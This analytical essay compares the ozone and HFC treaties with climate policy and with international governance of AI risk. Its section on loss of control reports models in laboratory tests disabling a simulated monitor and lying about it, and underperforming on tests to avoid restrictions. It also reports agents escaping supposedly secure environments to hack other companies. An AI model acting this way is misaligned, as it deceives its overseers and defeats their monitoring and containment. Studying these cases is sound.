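The dates for cutting HFCs depended partly on the substitutes. Companies could already replace HFCs in many uses, but not all. The Ozone Secretariat explains in an earlier draft of its note that some replacements worked less well in very hot places. That is why ten countries in the Middle East and South Asia got extra time.

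American manufacturers wanted the limits. Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015 with its refrigerant business, had spent more than $500 million on the next generation of refrigerants and held patents on them. While Congress considered a bill to limit HFCs at home, the company complained that delay would "reduce the value of these patents", as the Washington Examiner's *Refrigerator makers in peril as Congress fights over coolants* reports. Aerospace firms and car and truck makers objected that the bill might cut HFCs before they had workable replacements. Its supporters replied that many of these industries used less than 1 per cent of the country's HFCs, so plenty would be left for them. Congress passed the bill in December 2020.

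The carmakers' association, which had been among the objectors, later joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and eight other business groups in urging senators to ratify the Kigali Amendment. In their letter, the groups forecast 33,000 new manufacturing jobs and a larger American share of the export market for cooling equipment. They also warned that staying out could close some foreign markets to American companies, a reasonable fear because the amendment restricts trade in HFCs with non-members from 2033.

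On 21 September 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to ratify the Kigali Amendment, five votes more than the necessary two thirds (Senate Democrats, *Roll call vote*, 2022). But *Kigali climate treaty clears Senate hurdle* (Dillon, 2022) reports that more than half of the Republicans had opposed ending the debate. Supporters often talked about business. One speech in the Congressional Record recommended the amendment as a chance to "improve our economy, create jobs, and meet the challenge of China". A senator who doubted that climate change was serious could vote for it on those grounds, so a cheap enough remedy can attract people who do not agree about the danger.

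The amendment also did not meet the Senate's 1997 demand that developing countries act in the same period as rich ones, since China's cuts begin ten years after America's. Senators still objected to this, and before ratifying the amendment they unanimously added a declaration that China should no longer count as a developing country under the treaty. But with American companies expecting to profit, the objection was no longer enough to stop ratification.

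By mid-November 2026, 176 of the ozone treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

Governments still argue about the cost, however. Before their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's technical experts estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion over the next three years, allAfrica reported. Governments agreed on $695 million, little more than half the lower figure. The third step of the argument is therefore too strong, since cheap substitutes still left the parties with a dispute over cost, though one small enough to settle in a week.

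Ratification has not settled the matter inside the United States either. In 2026 the Trump administration gave industries five more years to phase out HFCs. Industry groups sued, arguing that the delay hurts manufacturers who have already invested in complying (Cheuk 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). One company, Alta Refrigeration, sued because it wanted the rules relaxed further (McKenna 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*). Still, industries rarely go to court to keep their own regulations, and this one did so because it had already paid for the substitute.

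The Kigali Amendment broadly fits the argument, but it was an easy test because the ozone treaty already had a fund, expert panels, trade restrictions and thirty years of practice. Nobody can say how far cheap substitutes would have got without them.

### Clean power

The price of clean electricity has fallen much further than the price of any refrigerant. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) gives the latest figures from IRENA, an intergovernmental agency that promotes renewable energy. It uses the *levelised cost* for power stations, which spreads the cost of building, financing and running a plant over all the electricity it will produce.

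| Technology | Fall in cost since 2010 | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 89% | $44 per megawatt-hour |
| Onshore wind | 71% | $33 per megawatt-hour |
| Offshore wind | 63% | $78 per megawatt-hour |
| Large four-hour batteries | about 95% | $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage |

More than 90 per cent of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produce electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant would have. Low building costs in China bring down the average cost of renewable power considerably. Without China, solar power averages $55 per megawatt-hour and onshore wind $51.

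The comparison also makes solar and wind look somewhat better than they are, because a megawatt-hour at noon is worth less than one available whenever the customer wants it. Dardour and colleagues estimate that at the best sites, solar panels with enough batteries to be 95 per cent reliable produce power for just under $85 per megawatt-hour. Power from a new gas plant costs more than that in Italy, Germany and Japan, at close to $100, but considerably less where gas is cheap, at $50 to $60. So the substitute is already cheaper for many purposes and in many countries, and falling battery prices are adding more.

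Countries added more than 690 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, about a fifth more than the year before, continuing growth that had exceeded the forecasts made in 2015. Yet their pledges under the Paris Agreement are still too weak and not binding.

Read literally, the argument fails here, because the substitute became cheap and binding commitments did not follow. Defenders of the argument can reply that commitments became unnecessary. A government that saves money by building solar farms will build them without a treaty, just as the ten countries in the earlier example would make cuts without one once the cuts were cheap enough. China added 440 gigawatts in 2025, nearly two thirds of the world total, and no treaty required it to.

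Paul (2026), in *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*, sees the voluntary electrification pledge at COP31 as a sign that markets and national policies now advance alongside the UN talks rather than after them.

The governments in Antalya, however, agreed to use more electricity but not to use less coal, oil and gas. Adopting a new refrigerant means giving up the old one, since a refrigerator filled with one gas has no room for another. But a country whose demand for power is growing can build solar farms and still burn as much coal as before. China has built more renewable capacity than any other country, and coal still supplies nearly half of its electricity. The Global Carbon Project reports that fossil carbon dioxide emissions fell worldwide in 2026. This may be the beginning of a decline, but it is only one year, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted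 the trade in oil and gas that year.

Action outside treaties can therefore explain why so many solar farms exist, but not why governments refuse to promise to burn less fossil fuel even though the alternative is now cheaper for much of their electricity.

### Who owns the old product and who sells the new one

DuPont could give up CFCs and sell their replacements to many of the same customers, but a coal company mostly cannot make a similar switch. Its mines, its machinery and its staff's knowledge of geology are no help in making solar panels, and most of the panels come from other companies in another country. Jehn makes a related point in a blog post on the lessons of the ozone treaty, which is that the firms that made CFCs also made many other chemicals, whereas a fossil-fuel company without fossil fuels has little left.

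In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021), Colgan, Green and Hale base a theory on two groups of asset owners. Some hold assets that cause warming, such as oil fields, coal plants and cattle farms. Others hold assets that warming threatens, such as beach houses and fisheries. Climate policy lowers the value of the first kind, and the lack of it lowers the value of the second. They call a dispute "existential" when an owner could completely lose something central to its livelihood, and argue that ordinary bargaining over who gets what share then no longer works well.

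Colgan and colleagues also distinguish obstruction from free riding. A free rider gains when other countries cut their emissions, but an oil exporter may lose. Suppose each cut, by any country, saves an exporter $1 billion in climate damage but costs it $3 billion in lost sales. The exporter is then $2 billion worse off whenever another country cuts emissions, so its best policy is to prevent a treaty altogether. Colgan and colleagues interpret Saudi Arabia's efforts to undermine the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C as this kind of obstruction.

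When solar power or electric cars get cheaper, fuel importers save money and have less reason to resist a treaty, but fuel exporters lose customers sooner. The argument about substitutes covers only the cost to buyers, so it leaves out the exporters' loss.

Saudi Arabia also offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In 2023 its delegates resisted naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. In 2025, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025*, it joined the Kigali Amendment, which sets binding limits on a group of greenhouse gases. The danger was the same in both cases, but the country's economy depends on oil, while refrigerants are only a minor part of it. The late start for hot countries presumably helped too. Other oil and gas exporters, including Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Algeria and Libya, remain outside the amendment, but so do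 Jamaica and Ukraine, and several of the countries that haven't joined have been dealing with wars.

Paying the losers worked for ozone because the sums were small. Colgan and colleagues cite an estimate that holding warming to 2°C could wipe out $4 trillion of fossil-fuel investments. That is more than 5,000 times what governments have just agreed to spend through the ozone fund over three years. Nobody would have to compensate every shareholder in full, and Colgan and colleagues suggest cheaper measures, such as taking over the pension debts of dying coal companies. Green, one of the three, goes further in her later book *Existential Politics*. She argues that climate institutions have failed because they measure and trade tonnes of emissions while ignoring who owns which assets.

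The theory is persuasive about Saudi Arabia but less so about some other cases. Norway is rich in oil yet fairly friendly to climate policy. Colgan and colleagues attribute this to its culture and institutions, and to the fact that it has moved much of its oil wealth into a diversified fund. They say ownership is a first approximation. But their theory predicts that owners will change sides when their assets change, and some carmakers have done so. Now that they hope to profit from electric cars, they back rules they used to fight.

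The users of a harmful substance can obstruct a ban, as its producers can. American strawberry growers used methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that also destroys ozone, to sterilise soil. Jehn recounts that research had already found it relatively easy to replace, yet the growers won exemptions for cases where a ban would cause "significant market disruption". The exemptions delayed the end of its use by years, and the disruption never occurred. This happened under the ozone treaty, with its fund and trade restrictions in place, so even the best available rules do not guarantee prompt action when a workable substitute exists.

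### Old equipment and missing substitutes

Nearly all the cost comparisons above are between new plants. The owner of an existing coal plant has already paid for it, so he compares the price of solar power only with the cost of keeping the plant running. If fuel and wages come to $30 per megawatt-hour, solar power at $44 would be more expensive, even though power from a new coal plant would cost far more than either. Countries in an HFC treaty can wait for most of the old equipment to wear out, because a car's air conditioner lasts only as long as the car, but a coal plant can run for forty years.

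Whole towns also depend on such plants. Colgan and colleagues describe Bełchatów in Poland, where a mine and its power stations supply a fifth of the country's electricity and directly employ 8,000 people in a city of 60,000. Cheap solar power elsewhere in Poland would do little for the residents unless it also brought them jobs.

High borrowing costs are a further difficulty for poorer countries. Solar and wind farms need no fuel, so nearly all of their cost comes at the start, and someone has to borrow the money. Dardour and colleagues find that national conditions such as inflation and the risk of default explain more than twice as much of the variation in financing costs as the choice of technology does. A panel that is cheap in Germany can therefore produce expensive electricity in a country where loans cost three times as much.

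Electricity is also only just over a fifth of the energy that people and businesses use directly. Hope (2014), in *Why we may never get a Montreal protocol for climate change*, thought that transport, industry and farming had no straightforward alternatives. Electric cars have made him look too gloomy about transport on land. He is still largely right about the rest:

- Steelmakers use coal to strip the oxygen from iron ore as well as for heat. Hydrogen can do this, but at a higher price.
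- Cement works release carbon dioxide from the limestone itself, whatever fuel they burn.
- Batteries are too heavy for long flights.
- Cattle and rice fields give off methane, and fertiliser gives off nitrous oxide, which no change of fuel will prevent.

The ozone treaty had gaps like these. Aircraft makers, for example, still lack fully satisfactory fire extinguishers. The treaty's members exempted such uses or gave them later deadlines, which they could do because the difficult uses were small. A climate treaty that exempted steel, cement, aviation and farming would leave out far too many emissions to meet its goal.

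### Conditions for a substitute to close a remedy gap

These cases suggest five conditions. Each comes with something that an outsider could look up or measure.

| Condition | What to check | HFCs | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| It covers most of the harm | What share of the harm comes from uses with a working substitute? | Most of it | Much of electricity and road transport, little of the rest |
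| It beats the equipment people already own | Does switching cost less than carrying on, or will the old equipment wear out before the deadline? | Mostly | For new plants, but often not for existing ones |
| It works in the countries that are holding back | How well does it perform there, and what does it cost to finance? | Less well in very hot countries, which got more time | Loans are expensive in many poorer countries |
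| The losers can sell it, or others can afford to pay them | How much of their income is at stake, and what would compensation cost? | Chemical makers sell it, and the fund is affordable | Most coal and oil owners cannot, and the sums are huge |
| Adopting it means giving up the hazard | Where the substitute spreads, does use of the old product fall? | Yes | Only partly so far |

Countries can reach agreement without a substitute. Those that stopped hunting fur seals in 1911 had no replacement for the pelts and relied on payments. Agreement is also possible when one condition isn't met, because negotiators can exempt a difficult use or give a hot country four more years. They have found it much harder to work around a powerful owner who would lose nearly everything, so the condition about losers probably matters most. But HFCs and fossil fuels differ on almost every row of the table, and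 two cases cannot show which difference was decisive.

The five conditions also come from the same cases they explain, so their fit with those cases is weaker evidence than it looks. A fairer test would be to fill in the table for a new danger before anyone knows how the negotiations will end. If a substitute met all five conditions and governments still had no binding agreement after, say, the seven years that Kigali took, something other than the cost of the remedy would be preventing one.

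## How much agreement there is on the dangers of AI

Advanced AI, unlike CFCs, is several hazards, and a person can believe in one while doubting another. A security engineer who has watched criminals use chatbots to write malicious code may think that machines escaping human control is science fiction. An economist may expect AI to hurt young graduates but doubt that it will ever help anyone make a virus. The answers under Dimitrov's three headings (extent, causes and consequences) therefore differ from one danger to the next, and governments could close the hazard gap for one while it stays wide for another.

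### The two international assessments

Two international groups of scientists assessed the dangers of AI in 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. Governments asked for this series of reports at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make today's systems possible, chairs the series. The European Union, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, including China but not the United States, nominated people to an advisory panel. The nominees gave only technical feedback, and the writers had the final say over the text.

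The UN General Assembly created the other group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms that began in February 2026, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. The United States was one of two countries that voted against their appointment. In July the panel published its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It covers more kinds of harm than Bengio's group did, including harm to children and the neglect of most of the world's languages, but the General Assembly told the panel to leave out military uses. The members serve in a personal capacity and affirm only "broad" agreement with the findings.

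Governments thus helped choose the people, but no government has approved a sentence in either document. A minister can therefore ignore both without contradicting anything her own delegates accepted, which is harder to do with an IPCC summary.

The two groups also overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, two of its other members advised him on the earlier report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups would be.

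### Cyberattack

Agreement is strongest about cyberattacks, because people already use AI to carry them out. Bengio and colleagues describe an attack, reported in November 2025, in which the attacker used AI for 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people stepped in only at critical decisions. In an American government competition, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In the spring of 2026 a newer model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

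Researchers can only infer how much AI has added to the total number of attacks. Ransomware and password theft have increased, but companies have also become better at detecting them, and investigators can rarely tell whether an attacker could have carried out the attack without AI.

Experts dispute whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. The United Nations panel reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, because AI helped them find the bugs first. But an attacker can download a model and run it where nobody is watching, while a hospital has to test a defensive tool before trusting it.

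In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish by itself. That finding was out of date by July, when AI *agents*, systems that plan and act with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies.

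### Biological misuse

Nobody has documented an epidemic started with AI's help, so the evidence comes from tests. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. Researchers also run *uplift studies*, which compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Bengio and colleagues found that the early studies showed little or no effect. In a more recent one, a model without its usual safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

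These tests do not directly measure the risk of a real attack. Some experts think most beginners would still fail to obtain the materials or do the delicate laboratory work. Experts also disagree about whether AI would help beginners more than trained people. A realistic experiment could settle much of this, but it might break national security laws or the treaty that bans biological weapons, so researchers ask volunteers to do similar but harmless tasks. The UN panel lists this among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

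In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters with strong records. They estimated that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had not expected AI to reach one critical level of ability until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025.

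### Job loss

Economists have better data on jobs, but the findings are mixed. The United Nations panel reports that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 has fallen by roughly 15 per cent, in relative terms, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Bengio and colleagues report that employment among older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. In Denmark, researchers have found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

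Attributing the American decline to AI is partly an inference, because the decline began in late 2022, when interest rates were also rising. The panel also warns of "AI washing", in which some employers may blame layoffs on AI because that is more flattering than blaming poor sales.

Experts disagree much more about the future. The most cautious forecasts the panel cites are that AI will raise productivity by less than 1 per cent over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold, wages fall sharply and workers' share of national income drops from about 60 per cent towards zero. In a large survey the panel describes, economists and other experts disagreed mainly about how labour markets would respond to a given amount of AI progress. Knowing exactly how capable AI will be in 2030 would therefore not resolve most of their disagreement.

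### Loss of human control

Bengio and colleagues define *loss of control* as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability and a position that gave it the opportunity.

Researchers have seen early signs of the ability in laboratories. When they told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Models also increasingly identify tests as tests in their reasoning, and some have scored lower than usual after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Researchers designed these situations to provoke such behaviour, so the results show what models can do more than what they usually do. The attacks in July 2026 are better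 evidence because nobody had intended the agents to leave their test environments. Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents had also communicated and cooperated beforehand. But the attacks fell far short of the irreversible scenarios that worry experts most.

The claim that such behaviour will grow into something irreversible is an inference, and experts disagree sharply about it. Bengio and colleagues record that some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. The UN panel warns that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, but says little about the doubters' views. This is a weakness, because the panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement.

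In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, partly because agents still failed at long tasks. Those agents could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. By the end of the year, the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That removes one reason for reassurance, but a system would still have to survive determined attempts to shut it down.

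### What experts and forecasters predict

Surveys give some idea of how much experts disagree, but the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how. The best-known survey of researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), which the research group AI Impacts carried out in late 2023. It went to people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. About 15 per cent replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

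One year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had held a tournament for specialists and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Since 2025 it has also run a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each round, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The two most recent rounds on long-term questions appear in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on answers from May and June.

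| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Median of 3% from AI specialists, 0.38% from superforecasters |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (2,778 researchers) | Will AI cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | Median of 5%, average of 16% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | When will AI outdo nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it does so this century? | Median of 2050 from experts, 2047 from superforecasters |
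| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Will there be a major harmful event driven by AI, with a minimum number of deaths, by 2050? | More likely than not, according to both groups |

The average in the 2023 survey is higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. The answers also changed with the wording. When AI Impacts asked specifically about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10 per cent, although this is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Researchers gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same odds for every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

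The Forecasting Research Institute also had a problem with wording. It asked its panel which of three scenarios for AI progress other panellists would later judge closest to reality, but at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. It corrected this after readers objected, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

The AI Futures Project, a small group best known for a scenario called "AI 2027", expects much faster progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier. One of its forecasts is for the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group's original model predicted when this would arrive from the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete, which is a narrow basis for forecasting anything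 beyond programming. But more cautious forecasters have a poor recent record. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated how well AI would do on standard tests by mid-2025, and the superforecasters were less accurate than the specialists.

### Why the researchers disagree

Bengio argues that the evidence for catastrophic risk has become much stronger. "There were a number of concerns that were only theoretical until this year," he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), citing deception and cheating by AI models as examples. In a United Nations (2026) press release, he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told the BBC that year that he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI leading to human extinction within three decades. He argues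 that there are very few examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. A control method that kept working as AI systems became more capable would presumably reassure both men.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the case is weak, although both contributed to Bengio's report. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change and cautious about handing over important decisions. In their view, a system would have to prove itself in less important work long before anyone gave it real power. They also reject the percentages in surveys like those above, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or an accepted theory from which to calculate the chance of one. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a house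 fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid.

Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to evidence of *marginal risk*, meaning how much harm AI adds to what people could already do without it, such as an uplift study that compares AI with an internet search. The July attacks count against part of their argument, because the agents reached other companies' systems without anyone deciding to give them that access. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this was a failure of ordinary computer security, which companies know how to improve.

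Much of this dispute is about who has to prove what. Bengio wants evidence that a more capable system will be safe, while Narayanan and Kapoor want evidence that it will be dangerous. Both sides can therefore accept the same laboratory result without changing their opinions.

Other researchers object that the whole argument distracts from people whom AI is already hurting. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors made this case in 2023, when they criticised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They pointed to exploited workers, biased systems and the power of a few companies. The UN panel has since collected many more examples. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes, and one translation program turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia.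 For these critics, good evidence means documented harm to identifiable people. By that standard the present harms are much better established than extinction, but anyone applying it in 1974 would also have dismissed the ozone theory, because no one had yet measured a loss.

### How this compares with climate science

In 1990 climate scientists could not yet show that people had caused the warming, but they had thermometer records going back more than a century and agreed on how greenhouse gases trap heat. Researchers who disagreed about future warming could wait for more measurements of the same planet.

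AI researchers have no measure as good as the temperature record. The nearest equivalent is the *time horizon* used by METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task that an AI agent can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the UN panel cites more recent estimates as short as four months. But the time horizon measures ability, not harm. Other tests quickly become too easy to measure further progress. The best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. By the time researchers have studied a model thoroughly, its developer has often replaced it. Another problem is that some models can tell when they are being tested.

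| | Extent | Causes | Consequences for other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming, as known in 1990 | Measured: 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century | Physics agreed, human share uncertain | Expected, but poorly known |
| Warming, as known in 2023 | Measured: 1.1°C | Unequivocally human | Shared, with the cost to each country disputed |
| Cyberattack | Many cases, no reliable total | Methods understood, AI's share uncertain | Attacks cross borders easily |
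| Biological misuse | No known epidemic | Tests suggest AI could help, by a disputed amount | A pandemic could reach every country |
| Job loss | Visible for some young workers, not overall | AI is one of several possible causes | Mostly felt at home |
| Loss of control | Laboratory results and a few incidents | Several competing theories | Extreme if it happened, but experts dispute whether it can |

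Biological misuse of AI looks most like ozone depletion did in 1987. Its extent and causes are uncertain, but every government knows what an epidemic would do to its people. If Dimitrov is right, governments are therefore more likely to reach agreement on it than the thin evidence suggests. Job loss is more like deforestation, because each government can treat it as a domestic matter. Loss of control is harder to classify. Every country would suffer, but a government cannot work out what it stands to lose while experts disagree about whether such a loss of control is possible.

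### Whether an IPCC for AI would help

The technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called in the *Financial Times* in October 2023 for an AI equivalent of the IPCC, and the UN panel is the closest thing to one so far. The IPCC's history suggests caution about what such a body can do, because the IPCC made better measurements of the climate hard to ignore but did not produce them.

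AI companies hold many of the measurements, and the United Nations panel notes that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. A panel limited to summarising published research would do little about this, but one with access to companies' data on usage and security incidents could probably narrow the disputes over jobs and cyberattacks within a few years. Disputes over biological misuse would remain hard to settle because nobody should run the most informative experiments.

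Discussion alone seems unlikely to settle the argument about losing control of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them discuss their reasons at length. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, and neither group moved much towards the other. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, but this was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Better tests might help more than discussion. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk among its priorities, so there is some agreement that the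 risk should be studied.

Speed is another difficulty. An IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, and line-by-line approval would be of little use for a finding that is out of date in five months. The UN panel plans to publish short briefs between its annual reports, which helps, but governments can disown briefs they have not approved. One compromise would be to ask governments to approve only a few findings unlikely to go out of date, such as the finding that AI can discover and exploit unknown flaws in software. The United States has already acted on that belief. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of what they could do in a cyberattack. American delegates would find it hard to dispute such a finding, although they might still object to the UN writing it.

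## How much agreement there is on what to do about AI, and which gap is larger

Governments have promised one another very little about AI. A remedy would have to settle the same five questions as a climate treaty, and people are still publishing proposals on most of them rather than negotiating.

| Question | Range of positions in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| How much restraint? | From no new limits to no superintelligence before 2040 |
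| By whom? | The leading companies by choice, American companies by law, or the United States and China together |
| At whose cost? | Hardly discussed |
| By what means? | Outside inspectors, waiting periods, limits on computing power, controls on chip exports |
| With what penalty? | Mostly a loss of reputation |

*Superintelligence* usually means AI that far outperforms the best people at almost every mental task. The 2040 date comes from the AI Futures Project. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group would get there by slowing research, making companies disclose more and spreading power over AI among more companies and countries.

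### What governments have agreed to

*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. He has also said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His position mixes doubt about the danger with dislike of the remedy, as did his reasons for leaving the climate treaties.

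The Trump administration's main response to the attacks of July 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed it on 29 September. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding". It has no legal force but leaves room for later laws.

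Xi Jinping says that AI must develop under human control. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report written mostly by Chinese researchers, gives a fuller idea of what Beijing wants. It calls for a framework centred on the United Nations and for equal access to AI, and it attributes export controls to a "zero-sum game mindset". The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and many American advocates of slowing down AI consider this part of the remedy. China cannot get these restrictions lifted by accepting limits on AI, whereas a country outside the ozone treaty could escape the treaty's trade restrictions by accepting its limits.

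In September the US and Chinese presidents agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the American one has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". The White House had said that both leaders agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing models. A week later neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,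 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The arrangement resembles the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members agreed to share information and keep talking.

Other governments have gone a little further. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Google and Meta had accepted outside evaluators in the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they probably did not object to testing itself. On 23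 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

None of these documents covers who would bear the burden of restraint in AI. Restraint would mostly mean forgoing income, influence and useful inventions, and those losses are harder to add up than the price of a power station. The choice of rule would still determine who bears them. If each country froze its computing power at today's level, the United States would keep its lead, much as big emitters keep theirs when negotiators start from current emissions. If every country accepted the same ceiling, China could catch up. The nearest thing to the ozone fund is a UN report on voluntary ways to finance AI skills and equipment in poorer countries,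 but that money would help them use AI, not give anything up.

### Designs for a treaty

Most published proposals would limit the computing power used to train a model, measured in operations (single calculations). More computing power tends to produce a more capable model, and it requires chips that inspectors could count. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals and found little agreement on the threshold. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulating at 10²¹ operations, while the campaign group PauseAI would start at 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ and would ban anything above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

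Any fixed limit on computing power goes out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less of it. The same limit allows more capable models every year, and some experts would revise it every couple of months. Negotiators in Montreal didn't have this problem when they set a limit on CFCs, because a ton of a given CFC destroys about as much ozone one year as the next.

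Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of government safety institutes would audit models above a threshold and could halt their development. They concede that nobody yet knows how to design tests that certify a model as safe. The institutes would therefore have to decide how much doubt justifies a halt, which is partly a question of values, as is the meaning of "dangerous" in the climate convention.

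Governments would also want to know how long a limit would last. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a ceiling on training that the NATO countries and China have accepted. After a fixed period, a new organisation would set the conditions for raising it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest large AI data centre took to build. Finke assumes that a country that broke the rules would lose little but its reputation. Kyoto's penalty was stiffer on paper, but Canada still withdrew. Some researchers have suggested that the signatories hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could shut down the systems of a country that cheated. No environmental treaty has had a penalty that strong, and no government has agreed to one.

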